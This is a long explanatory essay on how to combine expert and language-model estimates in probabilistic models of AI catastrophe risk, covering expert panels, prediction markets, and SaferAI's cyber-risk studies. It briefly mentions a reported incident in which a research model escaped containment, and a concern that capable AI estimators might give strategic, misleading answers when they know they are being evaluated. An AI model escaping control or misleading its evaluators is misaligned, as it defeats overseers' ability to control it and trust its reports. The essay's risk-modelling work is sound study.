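| 5 | 1,023 | 27 |

Using the same six numbers for every later period would save effort, but it assumes that governments and companies always react to trouble in the same way, and that a slowdown helps as much later as it does now. Neither seems likely while AI is changing this fast. The assumptions in the right-hand column may also be wrong. For instance, a law that slows deployment in one period will probably still be in force in the next, whatever has happened to alignment since.

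Each period also has to be too short for deployment to respond to trouble and then affect alignment again, or the original contradiction comes back. OpenAI's pause after its September 2026 incident lasted less than two weeks, so a model with one-year periods would miss that kind of feedback. Monthly periods would be better, but covering three years would take 213 estimates, even with the simplifying assumptions.

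## Dividing one model among separate expert panels

No one specialist can supply all the estimates for a model that needs hundreds of them from several fields. One solution is to divide the model among *panels*, groups of experts that are each responsible for one part. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, worked out when the parts fit together, and they call such a model an *integrating decision support system*. One of their reasons for dividing the work is that each field revises its part so often that a single large model would soon be out of date. They developed the theory for nuclear accidents and food poverty and don't discuss AI, but this reason clearly applies to it.

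### From an agreed structure to a score for each policy

The work has four steps:

1. *All the panels agree on a structure.* They decide which variables matter and which depend directly on which. The result is often a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows without loops, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. The panels also agree on which policies to compare and how to value the outcomes.
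2. *Each panel takes responsibility for some of the variables.*
3. *Each panel supplies only certain summaries*, conditional on the variables whose arrows point to its own. Often a mean and a variance are enough.
4. *A decision centre combines the summaries* and gives each policy a score, which is the average value of its outcomes.

Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, add that the panels must agree on which panel is the expert on each variable. Every panel must be willing to adopt the designated panel's beliefs about that variable as its own.

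The worked example has this form, with a policy panel, an economics panel and an alignment panel in place of the three specialists. Suppose the centre assigns 100 points to successful alignment and subtracts 5 for passing the law. If the arrows represent causation, passing the law scores 0.68 × 100 − 5 = 63, and not passing it scores 56. No panel gives an opinion on another's variables, so the conflict between expert rights and unanimity doesn't arise.

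Smith and colleagues call a system *adequate* if the centre can work out a single score for each policy from what the panels supply. If the alignment panel gave only its overall figure of 0.62, the system would not be adequate, because the centre couldn't tell how a change in deployment pace would affect alignment.

A system is *sound* if it is adequate and the centre can adopt all the panels' beliefs as its own without contradiction. The system doesn't have to include everything the panels believe. For example, an unpublished study might suggest that scientists have greatly exaggerated the number of cancers caused by Chernobyl. The health panel might find it convincing, but Smith and colleagues would leave it out until other scientists accepted it, because the centre has to be able to defend its figures. Such a rule would exclude a lot of the evidence about AI, much of which is new or confidential.

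### Independent uncertainties

The variables in such a system can depend on one another, and the arrows represent those dependencies. But each panel's uncertainty about its own numbers must be independent of the other panels' uncertainty.

Suppose the economics panel isn't sure that P(S|R) is 0.6 and thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The alignment panel thinks P(A|S) is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, which averages 0.8. With strong regulation, the probability of slow deployment and successful alignment together is the product of the two figures:

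| Economics panel's figure | Alignment panel's figure | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

If the panels' uncertainties are independent, the four rows are equally likely and the average product is 0.48, or 0.6 × 0.8. But both figures may depend on how seriously AI companies take the risk. Cautious companies would comply fully with the law and spend the extra time on alignment. If that were the only source of uncertainty, only the first and last rows would be possible, and the average would be 0.50. If a high figure for one panel always came with a low figure for the other, the average would be 0.46. The panels report means of 0.6 and 0.8 in all three cases, so the centre can't tell from the means which average is right.

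The error is again the covariance of the two figures, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations (1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the cautious companies). It is small if either panel is fairly sure of its number and largest when both are very unsure, as they probably are on many questions about AI.

Leonelli and colleagues show that a centre does not need complete independence if it wants only scores for policies, not a full probability distribution. In this example, zero covariance would be enough.

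### Evidence that separates by panel

The panels' uncertainties also have to stay independent as new evidence comes in. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (Leonelli, Barons and Smith, 2018) gives four conditions that together make the system sound and let each panel update its numbers without consulting the others. The AI examples do not come from that paper.

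| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | All relevant evidence is either known to every panel or held by the panel it concerns | Policy experts in government have seen secret test results that the alignment panel hasn't |
| Separately informed | A panel's own evidence doesn't bear on the other panels' numbers | The alignment panel studies only models that regulators approved, so its data also reflect how strict they are |
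| Cutting | No panel has used evidence that another panel would also want for its own numbers | The economics panel estimates deployment pace from sales that fell after safety failures |
| Commonly separated | Given only what every panel knows, their uncertainties are independent | Several panels' numbers depend on how cautious AI companies are |

They also prove that a system that starts out sound, with panels working separately, stays that way if and only if new evidence separates by panel. This is a requirement on the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence for given values of the panels' numbers. It must be a product in which each factor involves only one panel's numbers:

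likelihood = (factor for panel 1) × (factor for panel 2) × …

Their example is food poisoning. One panel estimates how often food is contaminated, and another estimates how often safety checks fail. In a sample of 100 foodstuffs, 50 are contaminated and the checks fail for 50, but both happen for only 5. If each panel sees only its own total, each estimates 0.5, and the centre multiplies these to get a 0.25 chance that contaminated food reaches the public. Someone who saw all the data would estimate about 0.05.

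The example seems to show a different problem from the one intended. The panels had agreed that contamination and failed checks are independent once the two rates are known. On that assumption only the totals matter, so the whole table would also give 0.25. Anyone who moves to 0.05 has in effect decided that the agreed structure is wrong, and neither panel could have discovered this from its own data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that every panel's model can perform well while the structure joining them is mistaken, and they suggest comparing the whole system's predictions with what happens after a policy takes effect. That comparison is reasonable for food policy but of little use for a catastrophe that happens once.

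### RODOS and the loss of uncertainty

After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, European governments took different, often conflicting measures, which confused the public. Several institutes then built RODOS, a shared system for advising governments in nuclear emergencies. Separate modules estimated how much radioactive material would escape, how it would spread, and what it would do to people, animals and plants.

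The output compared strategies. In one sample, relocating 706,000 people would prevent an estimated 3,200 fatal cancers and cost 28 billion roubles. Relocating only 3,000 and protecting the other 703,000 by other means would prevent an estimated 380 and cost 14 billion.

Different groups of scientists had designed the modules to work independently. A few modules were statistical, but many produced a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty. Calculating the uncertainty for the whole system would have taken a lot of computing power, and nobody knew which formulas would combine the modules correctly. So each module passed only a list of average values to the next.

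Smith and colleagues, one of whom worked on RODOS, warn that this can be very misleading. Suppose the wind is equally likely to carry a radioactive plume over a town to the north or a town to the south. The average path might cross the empty fields between them, and a module that received only the average would predict that nobody is exposed.

Averages are also not enough if the decision-maker dislikes risk. In their later work on food poverty, one panel predicts the percentage of pupils who will pass a set of school exams under each policy. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, and c measures how much the centre dislikes risk, the best policy is the one with the highest value of

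mean − ½ × c × variance

With c = 0.1, a policy with a mean of 60% and a variance of 100 scores 55. A policy with a mean of 58% and a variance of 20 scores 57, so the centre should prefer it. If the centre received only the means, it would choose the first policy.

### The UK food system and the price of oil

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype for comparing policies on food poverty. The prototype divides 16 variables among nine panels, which cover subjects such as household income, food supply, the weather and the economy.

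The price of oil causes trouble here because it affects food production, transport and people's ability to reach the shops, which different panels may cover. Suppose a family goes hungry only if food and the journey to the shops are both expensive, and each is expensive exactly when oil is. The food panel puts the chance of expensive oil at 0.2, and the transport panel puts it at 0.8. Multiplying their answers gives a 0.16 chance of hunger, but both answers concern the same oil price, so the food panel should put the chance of hunger at 0.2 and the transport panel should put it at 0.8.

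The problem would remain even if the two panels agreed on a probability. If both said 0.5, multiplying their answers would give 0.25, although the right answer would be 0.5.

Barons and colleagues take the shared variable out of both panels' models and give it to a separate panel. The other panels then estimate what would happen at each oil price. If the oil panel gives expensive oil a probability of 0.6, the probability of hunger is also 0.6. Barons and colleagues recommend the same approach for flooding, which can disrupt both the production and the distribution of food. The approach is similar to asking the alignment researcher for separate estimates with and without strong regulation. It requires someone to notice that two panels share a variable.

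The prototype produced these scores, which combine hospital admissions with malnutrition and the share of pupils who are disadvantaged:

| Policy or event | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.240 |
| Food costs rise by 25%, for instance after a no-deal Brexit | 0.281 |
| Food costs fall by 25% | 0.209 |
| Food costs fall by 15% and household income rises by 15% | 0.223 |

The scores show that the calculations can be done, but they don't test whether real panels could divide the work, because Barons and colleagues wrote all nine panels' models themselves. They used annual public data from 2008 to 2018 and left out social unrest, one of the outcomes council officers had asked for, because there was no data on it. The weather has its own panel, but its variable (days of frost) doesn't appear in any other panel's equations, so the weather can't affect the scores.

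### Do the fields that study AI agree on a structure?

Carlsmith's six premises and the four survival stories divide the question of AI catastrophe in different ways, and neither has an obvious place for a gradual loss of human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor would put slow-moving institutions between what AI can do and its effects on society, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend much more on what AI companies do internally.

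When experts disagree about whether one variable affects another, Barons and colleagues keep the arrow at first, unless everyone thinks the effect is weak, and check later whether it makes a difference. This avoids taking sides, but for AI it would mean estimating many more probabilities. Five yes-or-no variables in a chain need 9 probabilities, while the same five with every possible arrow need 31.

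The panels would also have to agree on values, which Carlsmith and the superforecasters did not. They would need to agree on who the expert on each variable is too, and this isn't always clear for AI.

Feedback between variables is a further obstacle. A model of the food system can omit an arrow from hunger back to the price of oil, but deployment pace and alignment affect each other. Smith and colleagues find that panels can't update separately in the networks usually used for variables that change over time. The time-series models they recommend instead have arrows between whole histories of variables, and these arrows can't form a loop, so a model that lets deployment influence alignment in every period can't also let alignment influence later deployment.

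### What panels would learn from an AI incident

Suppose an alignment panel estimates the chance that a new AI model has a dangerous fault, and a policy panel estimates the chance that oversight of the model fails. Each panel thinks its figure is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and their uncertainties start out independent. The table shows how likely the higher figure becomes after different kinds of evidence.

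| Evidence | Chance that a given panel's figure is 0.8 | Chance that both are 0.8, if still independent | Actual chance that both are 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One incident that required both failures | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One incident that either failure could have caused | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Ten deployments without an incident, where an incident requires both failures | 0.17 | 0.03 | Less than 0.0001 |

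If an incident required both failures, each panel can update on its own, because the incident's likelihood is one panel's figure multiplied by the other's.

If either failure could have caused the incident, the panels' uncertainties become linked. If the alignment panel later finds that dangerous faults are rare, an oversight failure becomes the more likely cause, and the policy panel should raise its estimate from 0.60 to 0.70.

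Ten deployments without an incident are strong evidence that dangerous faults are rare, oversight seldom fails, or both, but they don't show which. If the alignment panel then found that dangerous faults were common, the policy panel should conclude that oversight had been working well and lower its average estimate of oversight failure from 0.30 to 0.20. A policy panel working alone would keep the 0.30, and the centre would put the chance of an incident at 0.8 × 0.30 = 24% per deployment, when it should be 16%.

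Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in which investigators know only that 5 foodstuffs out of 100 poisoned someone. They say this evidence links the two panels' uncertainties through the 95 harmless foodstuffs.

Better records would help separate the panels' evidence. If companies reported how many models had dangerous faults and how many of those faults oversight caught, each panel would have its own count. After OpenAI's loss of control over a research model in September 2026, for example, the panels would need separate accounts of what the model had tried to do and why the containment had failed.

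Even so, Barons and colleagues say that evidence almost never separates when data are missing or when an unobserved factor affects several variables. AI probably has both problems, since companies may not report near misses and their general caution is hard to observe. The centre could exclude evidence that doesn't separate, but it would then ignore some of the most informative events. It could also use approximations that keep the panels separate. Smith and colleagues report promising preliminary results with these, provided that someone keeps checking the agreed structure against the data.

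### Markets in which traders edit the model

Someone has to appoint expert panels, but in a *combinatorial prediction market*, which Hanson proposed, traders choose which parts of the model to work on. An automated market maker keeps a joint probability distribution over all the questions, and a trader can change any probability in it, including a conditional one, by betting that the new value is more accurate.

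Suppose the market starts with the worked example's numbers, and a trader thinks that P(A|S) should be 0.9 instead of 0.8. The bet counts only if deployment is slow. The trader's gain or loss is then

b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b sets the size of the stakes. With b = 100, the trader wins 100 × ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 12 points if alignment succeeds and loses 100 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 69 points if it fails. The market's P(A) rises from 0.62 to 0.66, and P(S) stays at 0.4.

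Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that this logarithmic rule is the only one of its type that leaves the probability of the condition unchanged. An alignment researcher can therefore correct a conditional estimate without accidentally betting on deployment. If the trader instead made an unconditional bet that raised P(A) from 0.62 to 0.70, the market maker would also raise P(S) to 0.42 and P(R) to 0.51, because success is evidence for both.

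Because the market has only one joint distribution, it can't contain contradictions like the one between the alignment researcher's odds ratio of 4 and the policy specialist's 0.43. Any change to P(S|A) that altered the odds ratio would also change the probabilities of alignment given slow or fast deployment. But the two specialists might keep reversing each other's trades, and nothing in the market would show that they were thinking of different times.

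The main technical difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers, and earlier systems couldn't handle many more than 20 linked questions, according to Sun, Hanson and colleagues' *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012). Their method stores the probabilities as a Bayesian network and groups the variables into small overlapping clusters, so that the effects of a trade can spread from one cluster to the next. It also calculates the most that each trader could lose, so someone who bets on several conditions that can't all come true needs only enough points to cover the worst case.

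This works as long as trades fit the network. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) works out which kinds of trade leave the network's structure unchanged. In SciCast, a later market, traders could also add a missing link, but they had to place a larger bet if the link made the calculations much harder. So traders, unlike the panels, don't have to agree on the structure before they start. Laskey and colleagues report that their methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

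### Results from DAGGRE and SciCast

Researchers at George Mason University ran two of these markets with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. One of them, DAGGRE, covered world events from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016).

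Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day. That is roughly one forecast per question every four days, even before dividing the forecasts among conditions. Small payments for taking part caused large bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. SciCast lost its main funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, according to its Wikipedia article.

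There is little evidence on whether linking the questions made forecasts more accurate. Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, report that DAGGRE's ordinary market, which had no links, substantially outperformed a simple average of forecasts in its first year. They then tested links on one question, whether Greece would leave the European Union by June 2012. Researchers built a small network in which Greece could withdraw or the other members could eject it. Traders supplied probabilities for Greek withdrawal and for a German vote to eject Greece, and the network calculated the rest.

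Greece stayed. The forecasts' Brier scores, which measure the average squared error, were as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score (0 is perfect) | Roughly equivalent to a constant forecast of |
|---|---|---|
| Market's direct answer | 0.002455 | 5% |
| Network | 0.000032 | 0.6% |
| Network, with no forecasts below 1% allowed | 0.000124 | 1.1% |

The network's far better score reflects the difference between a forecast of 5% and one of about 1% for a single event that didn't happen. The market had already fallen below 10% when the test began. The researchers chose the conditional probabilities themselves, such as a 90% chance that other countries would vote the same way as Germany, so the test doesn't show whether traders can estimate them well. When the researchers asked about a Greek exit again with a later deadline, the network was less confident than the market that Greece would stay.

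A market on AI catastrophe would have the gap between conditional and causal estimates that affects all conditional markets, along with further problems. Someone would have to decide whether alignment had succeeded before a bet on P(A|S) could pay out. Traders would also have little reason to bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect on a correct forecast, so the market would have to concentrate on questions that could be settled earlier.

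## Giving all the estimates to the same people or to an AI system

Separate answers would be easier to combine if they all came from one source. A modeller who supplies every number can make "slow deployment" mean the same thing throughout and can notice when two variables share a cause. The drawback is that the modeller is an amateur in most of the fields.

### One author for every link

In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch built a Bayesian network for the risk that misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe. Pilditch's expertise is in modelling complex inference problems, not in AI, so most of the inputs came from estimates that AI experts and other writers had already published. These are the results:

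| Assumption | Risk by 2070 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| Someone has built AGI by 2070 | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

Dividing 1.68 by 5.32 suggests a chance of about 32% that AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith gave 65% for his similar premise about timelines, and his probabilities for the other five premises multiply to 7.9%. If the definitions are close enough to compare, Pilditch and Carlsmith differ by a factor of about 2 on timelines but only about 1.5 on everything afterwards.

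Pilditch's complaint about chains like Carlsmith's is that they give each event a single cause. In the essay's toy example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible and an 80% chance of being built if it is, which makes 24%. Pilditch then adds a second cause. There is a 60% chance of a strong incentive to build AGI, and a feasible AGI gets built 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it:

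0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

An estimate for "built, if feasible" should already average over futures with and without a strong incentive, so Pilditch isn't quite right to blame the drop from 24% to 17% on the missing cause. On these numbers, the average is 56%. Someone who says 80% is assuming an 88% chance of a strong incentive, probably without noticing. Drawing the extra arrow is useful because it makes that assumption explicit.

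The same incentive also affects whether anyone deploys the finished system. A chain can allow for this shared cause only if the estimator remembers that a finished AGI is evidence of a strong incentive and raises the chance of deployment accordingly. Adding a second arrow, from the incentive to deployment, makes the link hard to forget.

Pilditch reports finding several conditional probabilities that earlier work had overlooked or left vague. Finding them is a benefit of drawing the network, but there are no published estimates for links that nobody had considered, so the modeller has to estimate those using their own judgment.

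The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project first mapped the main arguments about AI risk and how their conclusions feed into one another, leaving most of the numbers for later. It found that general views about intelligence, such as how much human evolution can teach us about AI, affect several later questions, including how suddenly capabilities might jump. Some members later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in which readers can change the probabilities and see how the total changes. This makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

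### One panel for a whole model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, has one group of experts estimate all the numbers in a model. Each model covers one kind of harm, such as a particular type of cyberattack, and has four kinds of factor: how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

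The experts look at a task from a benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI systems) and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve. They then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had full access to that system. Each expert estimates alone, discusses the results with the group, and estimates again.

The same experts stay for the whole exercise because working on one factor helps them estimate the others. Murray and colleagues also warn against dividing a model too finely. Experts who each estimate a narrow step may picture different mechanisms, and their combined answers may not describe any coherent attack. The same problem arises when an alignment researcher and an economist imagine different kinds of fast deployment.

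Their simulation also keeps each person's answers together when calculating the total. It draws every factor from one expert, multiplies them, and then moves on to another expert. In Bates's survey, picking each step's answer from a different respondent instead reduced the estimate by nearly half.

One small experiment tested whether expert review catches mistakes. SaferAI's team falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three falsified estimates. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one person checking numbers in his own field.

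### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. A human panel estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them in a second round. One model can take up to a month of part-time work.

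The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty, or it may just be because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit.

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. The study measured whether experts did this and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert put a factor at a third of its level without AI, although the question was how much AI would help attackers. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. So using a single panel doesn't guarantee that even one person's answers are consistent with each other. The superforecasters who answered all of Carlsmith's questions had a similar problem.

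The models suggested that the best AI systems of autumn 2025 already increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Having the same panel give every estimate also doesn't put every link into the model. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed, but the method doesn't measure this. If the number of attempts does rise with the chance of success, the calculated total is too low, because multiplying the averages of two quantities that rise together gives less than the average of their product. An expert might be well aware of this link, but the questions don't cover it.

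Another shortcut is that experts estimate the chance of success for each step of an attack given only the step before it. This works if no step can succeed unless all the earlier ones have. Otherwise, it assumes that once the outcome of the previous step is known, earlier steps make no difference to the chance of success. That assumption may not always hold, because in the study's description, steps can occur out of order or more than once.

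### Why the questions multiply

Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop criticised the assumption of independence, also say that modellers keep making it because a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be linked. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. In the ransomware model, asking about every pair at all five levels of capability would add 225 questions to the original 50.

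Adding questions doesn't always improve a model. The workshop report points out that a parameter describing a link can be so uncertain that including it doesn't help, and gives this as a reason to use few parameters. It also recommends building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but the same result for which of three safeguards would prevent the most, which may be all a policymaker needs.

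People who know both a particular risk and AI development well are also hard to find, although Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread. Such people should be easier to find in cybersecurity, which Murray and colleagues consider closer to AI than biology is. A panel on AI catastrophe as a whole would also need members who understood alignment, economics and politics.

The workshop's participants suggested well-calibrated generalist forecasters as a partial substitute, but they weren't sure these forecasters could judge, for example, how much an AI system would help with one technical step of a cyberattack.

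### Language models as the panel

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on a wide range of text from every relevant field and can answer thousands of questions quickly. The cyber study used one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effect of AI in all nine scenarios. It prompted the model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts and compared the model's ransomware estimates with the human panel's.

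The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together to get the total. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

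The model's answers also sometimes implied that a more capable AI system would be less helpful to attackers, even though, according to the prompt, the system could also do all the easier tasks. The model may have based each answer on the task's relevance to the attack, or the tasks may have been in the wrong order of difficulty.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a more thorough test. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise. Three rounds with human experts typically take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz instead have language models play five panel members with different backgrounds, and another model play the mediator.

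Nobody knows the true values of the quantities that such panels estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first asked about something they could check. They hid the success rate of one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel predict it from the other agents' results. The two most advanced models did well:

| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (same order) | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
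|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

They then withheld information to see what the predictions depended on. Without the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A panel that can't tell agents apart will tend to score below zero, because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the rest. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, so the test mainly shows that language models know which AI systems are good at hacking. That knowledge is useful, but very different from knowing how a law would affect alignment.

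The panel members were also too confident. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The third test compared the models with human experts. In an earlier study by SaferAI, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that criminals could develop malware with AI systems of increasing capability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. On the ransomware model, the language models' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities, but less close for the numbers of attackers and attempts.

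The largest ransomware discrepancy that Lorenz and Fritz could explain involved a conditional estimate. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount *if* a victim pays, but four of the five members of each language-model panel started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Once the condition was explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. With a human panel, finding and fixing the mistake would have meant reconvening the experts.

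Rerunning a panel also allows a choice between shared and separate answers. A language model that remembers its earlier estimates is more likely to keep related ones consistent, while one that starts afresh each time can't anchor on its earlier mistakes. The odds-ratio check from the worked example would be an easy way to compare the two. One could ask for P(A|S) and P(A|not S) in one conversation and P(S|A) and P(S|not A) in another, then see whether the two odds ratios match.

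### Can a language model find the right subquestions?

Before estimating anything, a modeller has to decide which subquestions to include. Some researchers call a subquestion a *crux* if its answer would change someone's view of the main question. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can find cruxes.

They measure a crux by its *value of information*, or how much uncertainty its answer is expected to remove. The uncertainty in a probability p, in bits, is its entropy:

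H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the worked example, alignment has a 0.62 chance of succeeding, so the uncertainty is H(0.62) = 0.958 bits. Learning the pace of deployment would leave H(0.8) with probability 0.4 and H(0.5) with probability 0.6. The value of learning it is therefore

0.958 − (0.4 × 0.722 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.069 bits

The same calculation for strong regulation gives 0.011 bits. Pace is about six times as informative, so someone who wants to forecast alignment should find out about pace first. But the calculation uses the alignment researcher's conditional estimates, so it can't be done properly until someone has supplied them.

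Dai and colleagues avoided that problem by using prediction markets. They took 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they had eight language models each name one crux that events would settle within a given 30-day period. They then measured how far the question's market price moved when the answer to the crux came out.

| Source of the crux | Average score in bits | Equivalent to a forecast moving from 50% to about |
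|---|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 | 57% |
| A random moment in the same period | 0.007 | 55% |
| The best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than a random moment. The hindsight score isn't a realistic target, because some large price movements come from surprises that nobody could have named in advance. Scores also rose with general capability (correlation 0.90), so newer models would probably do better.

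Wording made a large difference. For the question of whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two people. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether police would arrest *and charge* someone. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and that crux scored 0.002. Specialists' estimates could differ in the same way if one takes "strong regulation" to mean that a law has passed and another takes it to mean that officials have begun enforcing it.

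Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, studied whether language models can identify the questions their own forecasts depend on. They asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts would disagree on, then generated many forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to extract the actual disagreements.

For one basketball game, a model predicted that the forecasts would differ over whether free throws would decide the outcome. One of the actual disagreements was about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

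To measure the overlap, the researchers combined the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing, and counted the groups containing questions from both lists. Across 59 basketball games, the overlap was 13.4%, lower than the 39.2% they found when they assigned the questions to the two lists at random. Across 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for random assignment.

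The study used mostly small models and counted trivial cruxes the same as important ones. On the Metaculus events, the model predicting the disagreements also wasn't given the search results that the forecasts used. Even so, the study is a reason to be careful about trusting a language model's list of the subquestions behind AI catastrophe. Comparing many forecasts should find more subquestions, although it can't reveal an assumption that every forecast shares, such as that slow deployment would come from regulation.

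### Objections to AI estimators

The most basic objection is that nobody can check the answers. Lorenz and Fritz accept this and look for ways to identify bad estimators. An estimator that fails on quantities with known values, or that ignores relevant evidence, is unreliable, and one that passes both tests deserves some trust. They add that the same limitation applies to human experts. This seems fair, but passing is weaker evidence of reliability when the real question is less like the test.

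Answers from one AI system may share mistakes because they draw on the same training data. Pilditch recounts an anecdote in which Abraham Lincoln points out that a second channel adds no support to a report if both channels carry the same story. Five characters played by one language model have much the same problem. In the ransomware study, characters on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the discussion and 0.5 after it, while the same character on different models still differed by 4.4. Asking one model to play both an economist and an alignment researcher would therefore produce fewer contradictions than asking two people, but partly because both answers would contain the same mistakes. Using several models helps, though they were probably trained on many of the same papers.

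Using AI to judge the risks of AI is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that as systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. The evidence so far doesn't show a consistent bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of AI's effect on ransomware than the human experts did, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones for the numbers of attackers and attempts when the AI was very capable. The lack of a consistent bias isn't very reassuring, because a system with a reason to mislead could imitate the human answers.

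Policymakers may trust human experts more, even where language models forecast equally well. The workshop report suggests combining the two, with experts overseeing and correcting the models' estimates. The cyber study did a little of this by having one expert look for implausible values.

### Testing estimates that cross fields

Some of these studies did involve conditional estimates that cross fields. The ransomware panel had to work out what an AI system's test results would mean for crime. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels under two warming scenarios. The specialists could take the temperatures as given, much as an alignment researcher would ideally do with the pace of deployment.

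For 2050 with high warming, each language model's median was about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. For 2300 with high warming, one model's estimate was 2.6 times the other's. Lorenz and Fritz could compare these conditional estimates only with the human panel's, so the results don't show who was right. If the language models and the human experts made the same mistake about how a condition would come about, it would count as agreement.

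The benchmark predictions have true answers, but they are all about AI evaluation. In a closer test, from *CruxBench*, Dai and colleagues gave other language models a crux together with its eventual answer and had them forecast the main question. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176, so the forecasters could make some use of a condition. *CruxBench* doesn't separate the results by whether the crux and the main question belonged to different fields. A follow-up could pair questions from different fields, such as a trade dispute and a chip maker's sales, and score the forecast for whichever condition came true. This would test forecasts but not causal effects, because the condition could be a sign of something else that affected the outcome.

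In an *uplift study*, a type of randomised trial, researchers give a random subset of participants access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups do on a task such as a hacking challenge. Because access is random, researchers can measure what the AI system adds. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials and then compare them with the results. This could directly check one step of a cyber model, but not how many criminals would take up the new tools.
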